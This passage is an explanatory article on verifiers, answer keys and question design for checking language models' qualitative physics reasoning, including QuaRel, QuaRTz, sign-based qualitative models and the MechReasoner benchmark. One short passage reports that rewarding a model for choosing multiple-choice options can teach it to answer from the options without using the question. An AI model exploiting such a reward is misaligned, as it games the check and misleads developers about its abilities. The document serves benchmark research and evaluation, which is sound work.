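# Verifiers and ground-truth checks for language model reasoning on qualitative problems

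## What a verifier is and why qualitative answers are hard to check

A verifier is any procedure, program or model that accepts or rejects an answer. Developers of large language models use verifiers to score and train models. For scoring, they give several models the same benchmark questions and use a verifier to count each model's correct answers. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several responses to a question, a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. This works best when a check takes little compute and is close to exact, as when a program compares a number with the right number or runs code against tests.

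A qualitative problem asks for a direction (does the pressure go up?), an ordering (which beam bends more?), a possibility or a necessity (can the valve stick open, and must it?), or an explanation, rather than a number or a program. *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems* (2026) describes qualitative mechanical problems as ones solved by qualitative reasoning, without the equations and formulae of a physics textbook. Such answers are hard to check. There are often only three candidates (up, down, no change), so a model that guesses will match the key about a third of the time. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, sometimes with hedges or with a reason that may be wrong.

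### Correct answers, keys and errors

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, define grading as deciding whether a response $R$ to a question $Q$ belongs to $A_Q$, the set of all correct answers to $Q$. Usually nobody can write out the whole set, so an answer key lists one member, the reference answer, which a person or a program produced in advance. Comparing a response with the reference answer is a sound substitute for checking whether $R \in A_Q$ when every other correct answer is a rewording of the reference. Not all questions meet this condition. When Chandak and colleagues reviewed the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, both annotators judged only 126 to be specific enough to answer without the multiple-choice options and to have a single correct answer.

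The answer key can also be wrong. Ground truth is the correct answer, even when the key differs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which the program that computed a tax benchmark's reference answers left out an instruction that a certain amount cannot fall below zero. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

Physics benchmarks have had the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions from six benchmarks and identify the cause of each apparent model error. Of 308 apparent errors, 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer, 95 from a grader that rejected a correct answer, and 19 from the model. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong,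 so these are shares of the apparent errors, not of all questions. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions applied, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gives 80 wrong answers and 20 correct ones, and the verifier's error rates are both 10%. It accepts 8 wrong answers and 18 correct ones, so about 31% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

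In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that what counts as an error depends on what the designer chooses to check. Accepting a correct answer reached through bad steps is a false acceptance if the designer wants sound reasoning, but not if the designer cares only about the final answer. This choice matters a lot for qualitative problems, because the right direction is so easy to reach by accident.

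When no answer key exists, developers often use a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or good. A judge must decide whether $R \in A_Q$ from only the question and the response, and the frontier judges that Chandak and colleagues examined erred mostly by accepting wrong answers.

### Water in a tank

Water enters a tank through an open tap and leaves through an open drain. Does the level rise?

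The facts given do not determine whether the water level rises or falls. The level rises if the tap delivers more than the drain removes, falls if it delivers less, and stays constant if the flows match. (In terms of signs, the sum of a positive and a negative quantity of unknown size can be positive, negative or zero.) "It depends which flow is larger" and "you can't tell from this" are therefore both correct answers. A more expert answer, also correct, is that the drain runs faster when the water is deeper, so the level moves towards the height at which the flows balance, rising or falling depending on where it starts. "It rises" is incorrect. "It may rise" is true but incomplete, and whoever builds the verifier has to decide whether to accept it.

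Suppose the question's author pictured a bath filling up and wrote "rises" in the key. A verifier that compares answers with that key rejects "it depends", which is a false rejection, and accepts "it rises", which is a false acceptance. The key therefore penalizes the models that read the question most carefully. Ansari and colleagues would class this as a benchmark error, because their definition includes assumptions that the intended answer needs but a reader cannot infer. The author can either add the missing fact (the tap delivers twice what the drain removes), which makes "rises" correct, or change the key to "it depends". Only the second repair tests whether a model notices that a fact is missing.

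A wrong answer to this question can be quite persuasive, as in this example: "The tap adds water steadily. The flow through the drain depends on the pressure of the water above it, which is low while the tank is shallow. So more comes in than goes out, and the level rises." The remark about drains is correct, but the answer assumes that the tank is shallow and that the tap adds water faster than the drain removes it, and the question stated neither. This answer matches the bad key. A judge without a key might pass it too, because each step seems to follow from the last.

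*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes how a model can fill in values for variables it never asked about and then answer with confidence. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), models may also detect that a question lacks information and still give a definite answer. So a model's trace, the reasoning it writes out before answering, could contain "this depends on the flow rates" and still end in "rises".

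Strong models make the same kind of mistake as in the tank example on research-level material. One question in the audit by Ansari and colleagues involved a claim that a certain system is superconducting, and GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the claim in all four attempts. But the question explicitly allowed the case in which electrons cannot hop between sites, and the system cannot superconduct in that case. The claim held for part of the permitted range, but the model accepted it for the whole range.

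A right answer can also rest on bad physics. "You can't tell, because water expands as it falls" would match a corrected key. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asked seven models that read both images and text to state the starting situation, the change, the result and the answer for a set of physics problems. Depending on the model, between 18% and 42% of the correct answers came with a physically invalid account. Bourigault's verifier can also abstain when a problem leaves out an assumption, such as one about friction. That is sensible, but it would suit the tank question poorly, because the missing information is the point of that question. "The facts do not settle it" is a definite answer there, and a verifier should be able to mark it correct.

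### Two meanings of independence

People who build checks like to call them independent of what the model has learned, and they mean two different things by it.

One is independence, since the verdict rests on a law or a measurement and not on text. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, built law checks of this sort, programs that test a stated claim against a physical law or measured data. When a model claims that a crystal reflects X-rays at a certain angle, a program calculates where that crystal's reflections can lie, using Bragg's law, which links the angle to the spacing of the atomic layers. It flags any claim more than half a degree away from all of them. The check needs no human label or model opinion. A judge is much less independent, since it has learned from much the same text as the model it grades. If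 a running tap usually fills the bath in that text, both may get the tank wrong. Kurban and colleagues argue along these lines that a judge, or a comparison of final answers, can miss impossible physics in a plausible chain of reasoning, and that testing the claims directly is less likely to miss it.

However, such a program usually tests only a necessary condition, which some wrong answers also meet. Their microscopy check flags a claimed feature size only when the feature would not fit in the image, so a wrong size that fits passes.

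The other meaning is that the question is independent, that is, the model cannot have memorised the answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, ensured this by inventing facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. No model could have seen these facts in its earlier training, so the researchers controlled exactly how much exposure each model had. Ordinary benchmarks don't guarantee this. Three of the six benchmarks in the audit by Ansari and colleagues draw on public material, and *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models tend to score higher on benchmark questions that also appear online.

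A check can have one kind of independence without the other. Kurban and colleagues used Bragg's law to check answers, but they took their data from public collections, so a model may have seen the pattern before. Davidson and colleagues invented their facts, but used a language model to compare the responses with the truth. The answer to the tank question can be checked by conservation of water, without relying on any text, but the question is so simple that models have very likely read something close to it.

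### Where the truth can come from

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, ranks checks by strength. Formal proof comes first, then execution against held-out data, then checks against a simulator, an instrument or a conservation law. Checking is weakest for interpretive claims, such as what a spectrum means. Most qualitative problems are similar to these claims, and the sources of truth for them differ a good deal in which questions they can settle.

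| Source of truth | What it needs | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative model | The system's parts and laws, written as relations between signs | Which outcomes are possible, which are necessary, and what the facts leave open |
| Law check | A claim precise enough to test, and a law or measured data | That a claim is impossible; seldom that it is right |
| Simulator | Equations and a value for every quantity | What happens in the cases someone runs |
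| Reference answer | A correct answer produced in advance, preferably the only one | Whether a response means the same as the key |
| Rubric | A list of separate criteria, and a grader to apply them | Whether an explanation covers the listed points |
| Judge alone | A capable model | An estimate of correctness or quality, with no guarantee |

The qualitative model is the only entry that deals with the tank directly. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) builds a benchmark on such models. Its program keeps every admissible interpretation of a system, meaning every assignment of minus, zero or plus to the system's quantities that satisfies all its laws. A claim is possible if at least one interpretation supports it and necessary if all of them do. The tank has three interpretations, so "the level rises" is possible but not necessary. A simulator set to two litres a minute in and one litre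 out will show the level rising, but that result describes only one run and doesn't answer the question.

Simulators suit other qualitative questions well. In *PhysMent* (2026), models ran experiments in a physics simulator before answering, and they did better on comparison and observation than on calculation. A comparison often needs only one well-chosen experiment.

The bottom rows of the table depend on a model's reading of an answer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that model graders often take partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion or add requirements that the rubric does not contain. A grader could easily make the first mistake with a tank answer that mentions both flows and then concludes "rises". *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that where no exact check exists, selecting outputs with an approximate verifier raises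 their expected quality but does not guarantee a correct one.

### Is checking easier than answering?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and much of the case for using models as verifiers rests on this difference, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson and colleagues separate three versions of it. In the computational version, finding a solution takes a search but checking one does not. In the aesthetic version, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. The factual version, the one they studied, is the difference between recognising a name and recalling it.

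They trained eight open models, from four families, on sentences stating the invented facts, and tested recall and recognition throughout training. The models always learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. They found a similar pattern in commercial models with real facts. When they asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they gave it a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. So if two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, checking both scores with the model will lead it to accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither.

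Accepting two contradictory answers is a recurring problem. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models produced only the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one as correct. A judge might do the same with the tank, passing "rises" in one response and "falls" in another because each sounds possible. This is a guess, because the study covered only single facts.

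For harder questions, the gap between verifying and answering can be very small. Chandak and colleagues compared the two abilities on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, and on competition mathematics. They counted a model as able to verify a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. The scores for verifying and answering were close, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. A judge without an answer key therefore needs nearly the ability to solve the problem, while a judge with one often only needs to recognize a paraphrase of the correct answer.

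Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. Chandak and colleagues compare answering to throwing a dart at a board that represents all the correct answers. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may be difficult to trace. For example, anyone can produce two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ can be hard. Having many correct answers doesn't by itself make checking hard, since there are infinitely many odd numbers and checking one is trivial. Explanations are probably hard to check, because there are many good ones and no sharp boundary separates them from the rest.

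The amount of work a particular check takes matters most. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that conservation and sign conditions can sometimes reject a physical answer with little work, but that with resistor networks, models failed to reconstruct the solution and made systematic checking errors. For the tank, one example with a litre a minute flowing in and two flowing out refutes "the level must rise". Confirming a "must" takes more work because every case has to agree. In one of Gusicuma and Freitas's necessity questions, about a device with linked electrical and thermal parts, a counterexample could lie in any of 3,888 reachable changes of state. GPT-5.5, no longer OpenAI's newest model, got 23.1% of the necessity items entirely right, against 79.7% of the items that asked which states were consistent with the laws. Each necessity item bundles several verdicts,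 and on single verdicts it scored 65.6%, where giving the same verdict every time scores 50%. A judge without an answer key would have to answer these questions itself before it could grade anyone else's answers.

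## Writing a question whose answer can be checked

The person who writes a question largely decides how hard its answer will be to check, and the first decision is the format. For the tank question, the writer could provide a list of possible answers specific to that question, ask for one of a few fixed labels (up, down, unchanged, undetermined), ask for every outcome that the facts allow, or let the model answer in its own words.

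| Format | What it makes checkable | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Whether the model picked the right option | Whether the model could have produced the answer itself |
| Fixed labels | The direction of change, with the same labels in every question | Sizes, reasons, and the conditions that would reverse the direction |
| Set of all outcomes | Each outcome wrongly added or left out | Reasons, and how likely each outcome is |
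| Free text | Anything the model writes, including a condition that the author overlooked | Exact grading, because a person or a model has to interpret the answer |

### Multiple choice

Multiple choice is popular because a program can grade it exactly, but a model can often find the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items held out from training. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, a two-option benchmark about common misconceptions, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where ten options per question make chance 10%.

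This works because right and wrong options tend to differ in ways unrelated to the question. For example, the right one may be the odd one out. Wrong options written by a language model seem to make this problem worse. On the older MMLU benchmark, which draws on human exams, the trained model scored 39%, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which added options written by GPT-4 Turbo, its margin over chance was more than twice as large. Filtering a benchmark doesn't reliably fix the problem. The trained model scored 87% on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers selected to reduce such problems.

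Choosing an option is easier than producing an answer. Chandak and colleagues give a short argument for part of this. Anyone who can tell whether a single answer is correct can also choose the right option, by checking each one in turn. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who knows that exactly one option is right may find it by eliminating the others, which is impossible when there is no list of options. When the researchers removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, accuracy dropped by over 20% across models.

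A model that answers correctly from the options alone may not be cheating. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave reasoning models only the options and studied their traces. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options or inferred the missing question. *BenchMarker* found that three large models voting together could answer 83% of TruthfulQA items from the options, but that fell to 6% once the audit set aside the items where they had also guessed the question.

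That is a better defense of the models than of the multiple-choice format. The Qwen3-4B training experiment showed that rewarding a model for picking the right option can teach it to choose without using the question. A developer who uses multiple choice as a training reward risks teaching a model to do the same.

Strong models now seem to gain little from eliminating wrong options on an ordinary test. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options of several related questions into one long list, so that a model could no longer succeed by ruling out a few implausible answers. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the strongest model lost 3 percentage points and the weakest lost 24. On MMLU-Pro, the strongest lost only 1. But the right answer was still on the list, so the models only had to recognise it. This may be why pooling lowered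 strong models' scores much less than removing the options did on GPQA-Diamond, although the two studies tested different models.

Two tailor-made options for a qualitative question can also mean the same thing. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option. *BenchMarker* estimates that 22% of MMLU-Pro questions have a "wrong" option that is correct, up from 10% in MMLU.

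### Fixed labels and sets of outcomes

Using the same labels for every question removes most of these problems. If the choices are always "up, down, unchanged, undetermined", a model that is given only the choices can learn only how often each one is right.

How often each label is the right answer can still matter a lot. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) took findings from economics and finance papers and asked models for the direction of each effect: positive, negative, none or mixed. Most effects were positive or negative. Averaged over 19 models, accuracy was 78% for "positive" and 64% for "negative", but 35% for "mixed" and 19% for "none". The best models' overall score of about 84% hides most of this variation, so a benchmark with fixed labels should report accuracy for each label.

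The labels also need careful definitions. In *EconCausal*, "none" means that a study reported no statistically significant effect. There may have been no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. For a physical question, these would be two different answers, "unchanged" and "undetermined". "Mixed" covers effects that differ between groups and effects that change sign between analyses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this label merges several patterns and suggest splitting it.

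Asking for every possible outcome is more demanding. The tank's level can rise, fall or stay constant, so the right answer lists all three, and a blind guess among the seven non-empty sets of outcomes is right one time in seven. A model that answers only "rises" has said nothing false but has missed two outcomes. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) scores such answers by exact match and by precision (the share of listed items that are right) and recall (the share of right items that are listed), which separate wrong additions from omissions. One kind of error can do much more harm than the other. In a safety review, leaving out "the valve can stick open" is probably worse than listing a failure that cannot happen.

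When a question has several correct answers, models commonly leave some out. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions with several correct options. The larger models had a precision above 80%, but no model got the whole set right more than 42% of the time, mostly because they selected too few. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones. Telling three of the models how many options were correct raised their average exact-match score from 33% to 54%. Wording a question as "name the three possible outcomes" therefore gives away a good part of the answer.

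### Free text

A free-text question gives the model no answer options to exploit, and it is the only format in which a model can point out something the question's author missed. Grading free-text answers has become easier because recent language models can compare them with a reference answer about as consistently as people do.

The bigger problem with open questions is vagueness. In a multiple-choice question, the reader can often tell from the options what kind of answer the author wants and how precise it should be. Without them, a reader could answer "what happens to the level?" with a direction, a speed or an explanation. *BenchBench* (2026), a study of models that write benchmarks, found that sets with more open questions depended more on rubrics and left more room for ambiguity. Fixed labels are usually better for a question about direction, while free text makes more sense when the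 reason is what matters.

### QuaRel and QuaRTz

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built two early datasets of questions about how one quantity affects another. The first, *QUAREL* (Tafjord, Clark and colleagues, 2018), contains 2,771 short stories, each with a question and two possible answers, and covers 19 properties such as friction, speed and loudness. In one story, Alan's toy car rolls further on a wood floor than on a thick carpet, and the question is which surface has more resistance.

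A very small theory fixes the answers. It consists of statements of two kinds. The statement q+(A, B) means that when A goes up, B goes up, and q−(A, B) means that when A goes up, B goes down. Each story becomes a comparison of two "worlds", here the car on wood (world 1) and the car on carpet (world 2). The answer then follows in three steps:

1. The story gives qrel(distance, higher, world1), meaning that the distance is greater in world 1.
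2. The theory contains q−(friction, distance), so the world with the greater distance has less friction.
3. Friction is therefore higher in world 2, and the answer is the carpet.

A program can carry out these steps, so nobody has to judge whether "the carpet" sounds right. People still had to translate each story into this notation. Three crowdworkers per question answered simple follow-up questions (which property do the options ask about? is it higher or lower in the correct answer?), and the researchers assembled the notation from their replies. A person who answered a sample of the stories scored 96.4%, and the few failures came from annotation errors or ambiguous wording.

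This theory is too simple for the tank, where two influences push the level in opposite directions. Each QuaRel question involves one relation, with everything else assumed equal, so it always has a definite answer. Lian and Forbus (2025), in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation*, also object to the two-world scheme, which fails when a question compares more things or more quantities.

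The second dataset, *QUARTZ* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), replaced the fixed list of properties with 400 general sentences, such as "More pollutants mean poorer air quality." Crowdworkers wrote questions that applied each sentence to a particular situation, but they reversed the direction of the sentence only 10% of the time. If the sentence said "more rain", the question usually did too, so a model could often answer by matching words. Other workers therefore turned each question around ("less rain" for "more rain") so that the other option became correct. Half of the final 3,864 questions are reversed.

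The reversed questions revealed a weakness that the originals did not. A version of BERT, an early language model, trained on general science questions scored 76% on the originals and 33% on the reversed ones, where chance is 50%. Models trained only on the original questions also did worse than chance on the reversed ones. After training on both kinds, models scored about the same on each. Anyone writing questions about direction should probably include reversed versions, since reversing a question takes little work and can expose a model that merely associates rain with wetness.

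Lian and Forbus used QuaRTz to test whether a language model could help a hand-built system turn everyday sentences into explicit qualitative models. Their system parses sentences with written rules and a large knowledge base. Phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft, rephrased difficult sentences and helped add missing meanings for comparative words. The task was to name the quantities in 81 of the general sentences and say which way each one changes, not to answer the dataset's questions. Out of 100, the rule-based system alone scored 11.8, the combination scored 30.9, and Phi-4 alone scored 87.9. QuaRTz has been online since 2019, so Phi-4 may well have seen it in training.

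The breakdown of these scores is more useful to a question writer than the ranking. Once a system identified a quantity, it got the direction right at least 90% of the time in every configuration. Systems had more trouble naming the quantity as the answer key did. One sentence reads "Convection on early Earth was faster and so plate tectonics was faster." The key lists the age of the Earth as the cause. Phi-4 answered convection and received no credit, although the sentence seems to present faster convection as the cause. Naming the quantities in the question avoids this kind of dispute.

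### Rewriting a vague question

The answer to "What happens to the pressure when you heat a gas?" depends on the container. In a rigid container the pressure goes up, which is the answer many people would give. Under a piston that moves freely, the gas expands and the pressure stays the same. Six steps turn this into a question a program can grade.

1. State the assumptions. A piston seals a fixed amount of ideal gas in a cylinder. ("Ideal" means that the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature divided by the volume.) This excludes leaks, condensation and other exceptions that a careful reader might raise.
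2. Name what stays constant. With the piston locked, the volume does. With the piston free to move under a constant load, the pressure does. Context of this kind helps models too: in *EconCausal*, adding the economic setting to a question raised average accuracy from 68.0% to 73.6%.
3. Allow "undetermined", and print it on every question, including those with a definite answer. Otherwise its appearance gives the answer away. It should mean "these facts do not settle the matter", which is different from "I don't know".
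4. Separate "can happen" from "must happen". If the gas gets hotter while the piston moves outward, the pressure can rise but doesn't have to. "Does the pressure rise?" leaves the reader to guess which is meant. These are the possible and necessary claims of Gusicuma and Freitas.
5. Fix the level of detail. The question should compare the final pressure with the starting pressure and ask for one label. Then nobody has to decide whether "it rises at first and then settles" counts as "rises".
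6. Discard any question that still has several defensible answers. "Why does the pressure rise?" is one. The molecules hit the walls harder, they hit them more often, and the locked piston stops the gas from expanding. All three are good answers, so this question needs a rubric.

The result could read: "A piston seals a fixed amount of ideal gas in a cylinder. The gas's temperature and volume both end up higher than they started. From this information alone, is the final pressure higher than the initial pressure, lower, the same, or impossible to determine?"

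The answer is "undetermined", and three cases prove it. Suppose the absolute temperature rises by 10%. If the volume grows by 5%, the pressure ends about 5% higher. If the volume grows by 10%, the pressure doesn't change, and if it grows by 20%, the pressure ends about 8% lower.

Small changes to the facts produce the other three labels:

| Facts about the gas | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Hotter, with the piston locked | Higher |
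| Same temperature, larger volume | Lower |
| Hotter, with the piston free to move under a constant load | Same |
| Hotter, larger volume, load unknown | Undetermined |

This extends the idea behind QuaRTz's reversed questions to answers that have no opposite. A model that always associates heating with higher pressure gets one of the four right.

A benchmark that uses the "undetermined" label also needs questions with definite answers, because the label's presence changes how models behave. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers to some questions from their pooled lists and told the models they could reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still picked an answer for 87% to 100% of those questions. In an ordinary multiple-choice version with "none of these" printed as an option, every model made this mistake less often, but ten of the eleven models tested wrongly chose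 "none" more often when the right answer was listed. Without questions that have definite answers, a benchmark would miss this second error, and a model that always answered "undetermined" would get a perfect score.

Discarding questions can shrink a benchmark and change its mix of subjects. Chandak and colleagues also looked for specific questions with a single answer in MMLU-Pro. A language model first screened the 12,000 questions and kept about 5,500. Two people then reviewed 800 of these and agreed on 493. Law, psychology and history lost many of their questions, while subjects with numerical answers lost fewer. A benchmark filtered this way is easier to grade but provides less evidence about the subjects where qualitative answers are most common, so it is worth trying to rewrite a question before discarding it.

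Language models can't yet reliably rewrite flawed questions. *BenchMarker* gave GPT-5.2 TruthfulQA questions and a list of their writing errors, and asked it to fix the errors. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten questions had a new error. Someone who hasn't seen the answer key should therefore answer each rewritten question before it is used. If their answer differs from the key and they can defend it, the question needs another revision.

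## Deriving the correct answers from a qualitative model

A person can list every outcome for the tank or the gas cylinder by hand. A circuit with dozens of linked voltages and temperatures requires a program that works with directions of change instead of numbers. Artificial intelligence researchers built such programs in the 1980s, in a field they called qualitative physics. Their methods can produce an answer key for questions about what can happen and what must happen, without a person or language model deciding each answer.

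### Signs instead of numbers

Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, gave each quantity only a few values, usually minus, zero and plus. A law of physics then becomes a constraint on signs, which they call a confluence. For a valve the constraint is

$$\partial P + \partial A - \partial Q = 0$$

where the three terms are the changes in the pressure across the valve, in the area open to the flow, and in the flow itself. If the area grows while the flow stays constant, the pressure must fall. Nothing else in the system can alter that conclusion, because every constraint has to hold on its own.

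Two other researchers published related methods in the same year. Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, described systems through processes such as heating and boiling, and compared quantities with one another as well as with zero. Comparing water's temperature with its boiling point, for example, makes it possible to infer that water heated in a sealed container can boil and that the container can then explode. Kuipers (1984), in *Commonsense Reasoning about Causality*, weakened differential equations so that a law might state only that one quantity rises with another. When such a description doesn't determine what happens next, the prediction branches into the possible outcomes.

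All three methods can return a set of possibilities when the facts are incomplete, as a question about a tank with unmeasured flows requires.

Gusicuma and Freitas built their MechReasoner benchmark on confluences. They write each law as a list of signed terms that add up to zero. The law holds if all the terms are zero, or if at least one is positive and at least one is negative. With $s_1, \dots, s_m$ for the signs of the terms, the rule is

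$$\big(\forall j:\ s_j = 0\big)\ \text{ or }\ \big(\exists j:\ s_j = +\ \text{ and }\ \exists k:\ s_k = -\big)$$

Numbers that add up to zero are either all zero or include both positive and negative numbers, so the rule never excludes a pattern of signs that can occur. For a single law in which each quantity appears once, every pattern the rule allows can also occur, because whenever a pattern has a plus and a minus in it, some choice of sizes makes the terms cancel.

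### The tank in signs

Let $I$ be the flow into the tank, $O$ the flow out, and $D$ the rate at which the level changes. Water is conserved, so $I - O - D = 0$ in suitable units.

With the tap and the drain both open, $I$ is positive and $-O$ is negative. The law already has a positive and a negative term, so it holds whatever the sign of $D$. The tank therefore has three admissible interpretations, with the level falling, steady or rising.

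With the drain closed, the terms are plus, zero and $-D$. The law requires a negative term, and only $-D$ can be negative, so $D$ must be plus. A steady level would leave one positive term and two zeros, which breaks the law. The other two cases work the same way.

| Tap | Drain | Signs of $I$ and $-O$ | Admissible signs of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | +, − | −, 0, + |
| Open | Closed | +, 0 | + |
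| Closed | Open | 0, − | − |
| Closed | Closed | 0, 0 | 0 |

Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of admissible interpretations. A claim is possible if it is true in at least one member of $\mathcal{I}$ and necessary if it is true in every member. For example, closing the drain leaves only interpretations in which the level rises, so "the level rises" changes from merely possible to necessary.

A claim is necessary exactly when its negation is impossible, so a verifier can use one search procedure to test for both necessity and possibility. New facts can only remove interpretations. They can make a possible claim necessary or impossible, but as long as the facts are consistent, they never overturn a claim that was already necessary. Forbus asked for this property, so that more information would add conclusions without changing earlier ones. A verifier should first check that the facts are consistent.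 If they contradict each other, $\mathcal{I}$ is empty, and every claim counts as necessary because there is no interpretation in which it is false.

Grading a claim is then mechanical. "It must rise" fails because $D$ can be zero or minus. "It can rise" passes. "You can't tell" also passes, because $D$ has more than one admissible sign. A person or a model still has to decide which of these claims an answer makes, and a bare "it rises" probably means "it must rise".

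Signs alone cannot express the repair that adds a size, "the tap delivers twice what the drain removes". Modellers usually handle this by adding a quantity. Kuipers (1986) points out in *Qualitative Simulation* that a system of signs can represent a threshold $a$ if the modeller defines $y = x - a$ and tracks the sign of $y$. For the tank, the modeller can define $N$ as the inflow minus the outflow, state that $N$ is positive, and add the law $N - D = 0$, which leaves a rising level as the only possible answer.

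Deriving the expert's answer, that the level moves towards a balance, requires a law relating outflow to depth and a way to track the tank over time. *Comparison between behavioral and structural explanation in learning by model-building* presents a model like this for a bathtub.

The amount of water in the bathtub falls to a steady value, rises to a steady value, or drops almost to nothing, depending on how much there is at the start. The program lists all three outcomes when it doesn't have enough information to determine which one occurs.

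### When signs admit too much

A single law gives exact results, but several laws together can allow situations that are impossible in any real system. Suppose the tank has two gauges, each showing how fast the level changes, and the model has the laws $I - O - D_1 = 0$ and $I - O - D_2 = 0$, one for each gauge. When both flows are positive, each law holds for any sign of its own gauge. The solver therefore accepts all nine combinations of signs, including one in which the first gauge shows the level rising and the second shows it falling. In reality both gauges equal $I - O$ and always agree, but the signs alone don't preserve that information. Adding the law $D_1 - D_2 = 0$ removes the six false combinations.

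Kuipers found the same problem in predictions over time. In 1986 he proved that his program, QSIM, predicts every behaviour that a real system obeying the given laws could show, but that some of its predictions match no real system. His example is a weight on a spring, sliding without friction. QSIM predicts that after one full swing the weight could return at its original speed, slower, or faster. Only the first can happen. When he added the conservation of energy as an explicit law, the false predictions disappeared. QSIM could not derive that law, although the law follows from those it already had.

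Brown and de Kleer had set a stronger criterion for a correct prediction. A description in signs covers a class of devices, such as all tanks with an open tap and an open drain. Each device in the class must match one of the predicted interpretations, and each interpretation must match at least one device. The tank meets both requirements. Its level can rise, stay the same or fall, and these outcomes occur when two litres flow in and one flows out, one flows in and one out, and one flows in and two out. The spring fails the second requirement because at least one of its interpretations matches no device in its class.

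Yılmaz and Say (2006), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, explain why better programming won't eliminate every false prediction. Some are easy to fix. In the law $A + Z = A$, for instance, $Z$ must be zero, but a check on signs alone allows nonzero values whenever $A$ is nonzero, and a little algebra rules them out. But in 2003 Say and Akın proved that no program using QSIM's language can keep every real behaviour and exclude every false one. Such a program would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, a question about whole-number solutions of equations that no algorithm can answer in general. Yılmaz and Say showed that the limit remains even if the language has only addition, multiplication, constants and rates of change. These proofs concern what any program can do across all models, so for a particular set of simple devices there may still be an answer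 key that includes every real behaviour and no false ones.

Some labels in the answer key are more reliable than others. "Necessary" and "impossible" are reliable if the laws are right and the solver never drops a real case, because the solver has then checked every real case. "Possible" and "not necessary" each depend on finding one example, which may be a case that cannot really occur. *Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 2001) concludes that an automatic search through QSIM's predictions can prove that something always happens, but not that it may happen.

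### How MechReasoner works

Gusicuma and Freitas released MechReasoner in September 2026. Its 18 mechanisms are electrical circuits, bodies exchanging heat, and sliding or rotating machinery. Twelve come from the standard library of Modelica, a language engineers use to write simulations, and the other six combine the same kinds of parts.

A mechanism is first described as a list of parts, the connections between them, and the sign laws for each part. A part may have several states with different conditions. A spring, for example, can be unloaded or loaded in either direction. For each combination of part states, a solver finds every admissible interpretation. If it finds none, that combination cannot occur.

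The program then builds a graph in which each node is a combination of part states and one interpretation, and each edge is a permitted change from one node to another. A quantity may move only to a neighbouring value, so a rising level has to become steady before it can fall. The change must also match the direction in which the quantity was moving and have a cause under the laws. A part can change state only if the model includes that change and its conditions hold.

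Finally, the program generates questions from the interpretations and the graph and computes their answers. Each prompt contains everything needed to solve its question, so prompts can be as long as about 74,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,120 questions in six families.

| Family | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| State consistency | Which combinations of part states have at least one admissible interpretation |
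| Plausibility | Which of 32 short histories could happen |
| Necessity | Which of four "if this now, then that next" claims always hold |
| Transitions | Every change of part state that can occur within a few steps |
| Functional recovery | Whether each repair plan is unsafe, too late or successful |
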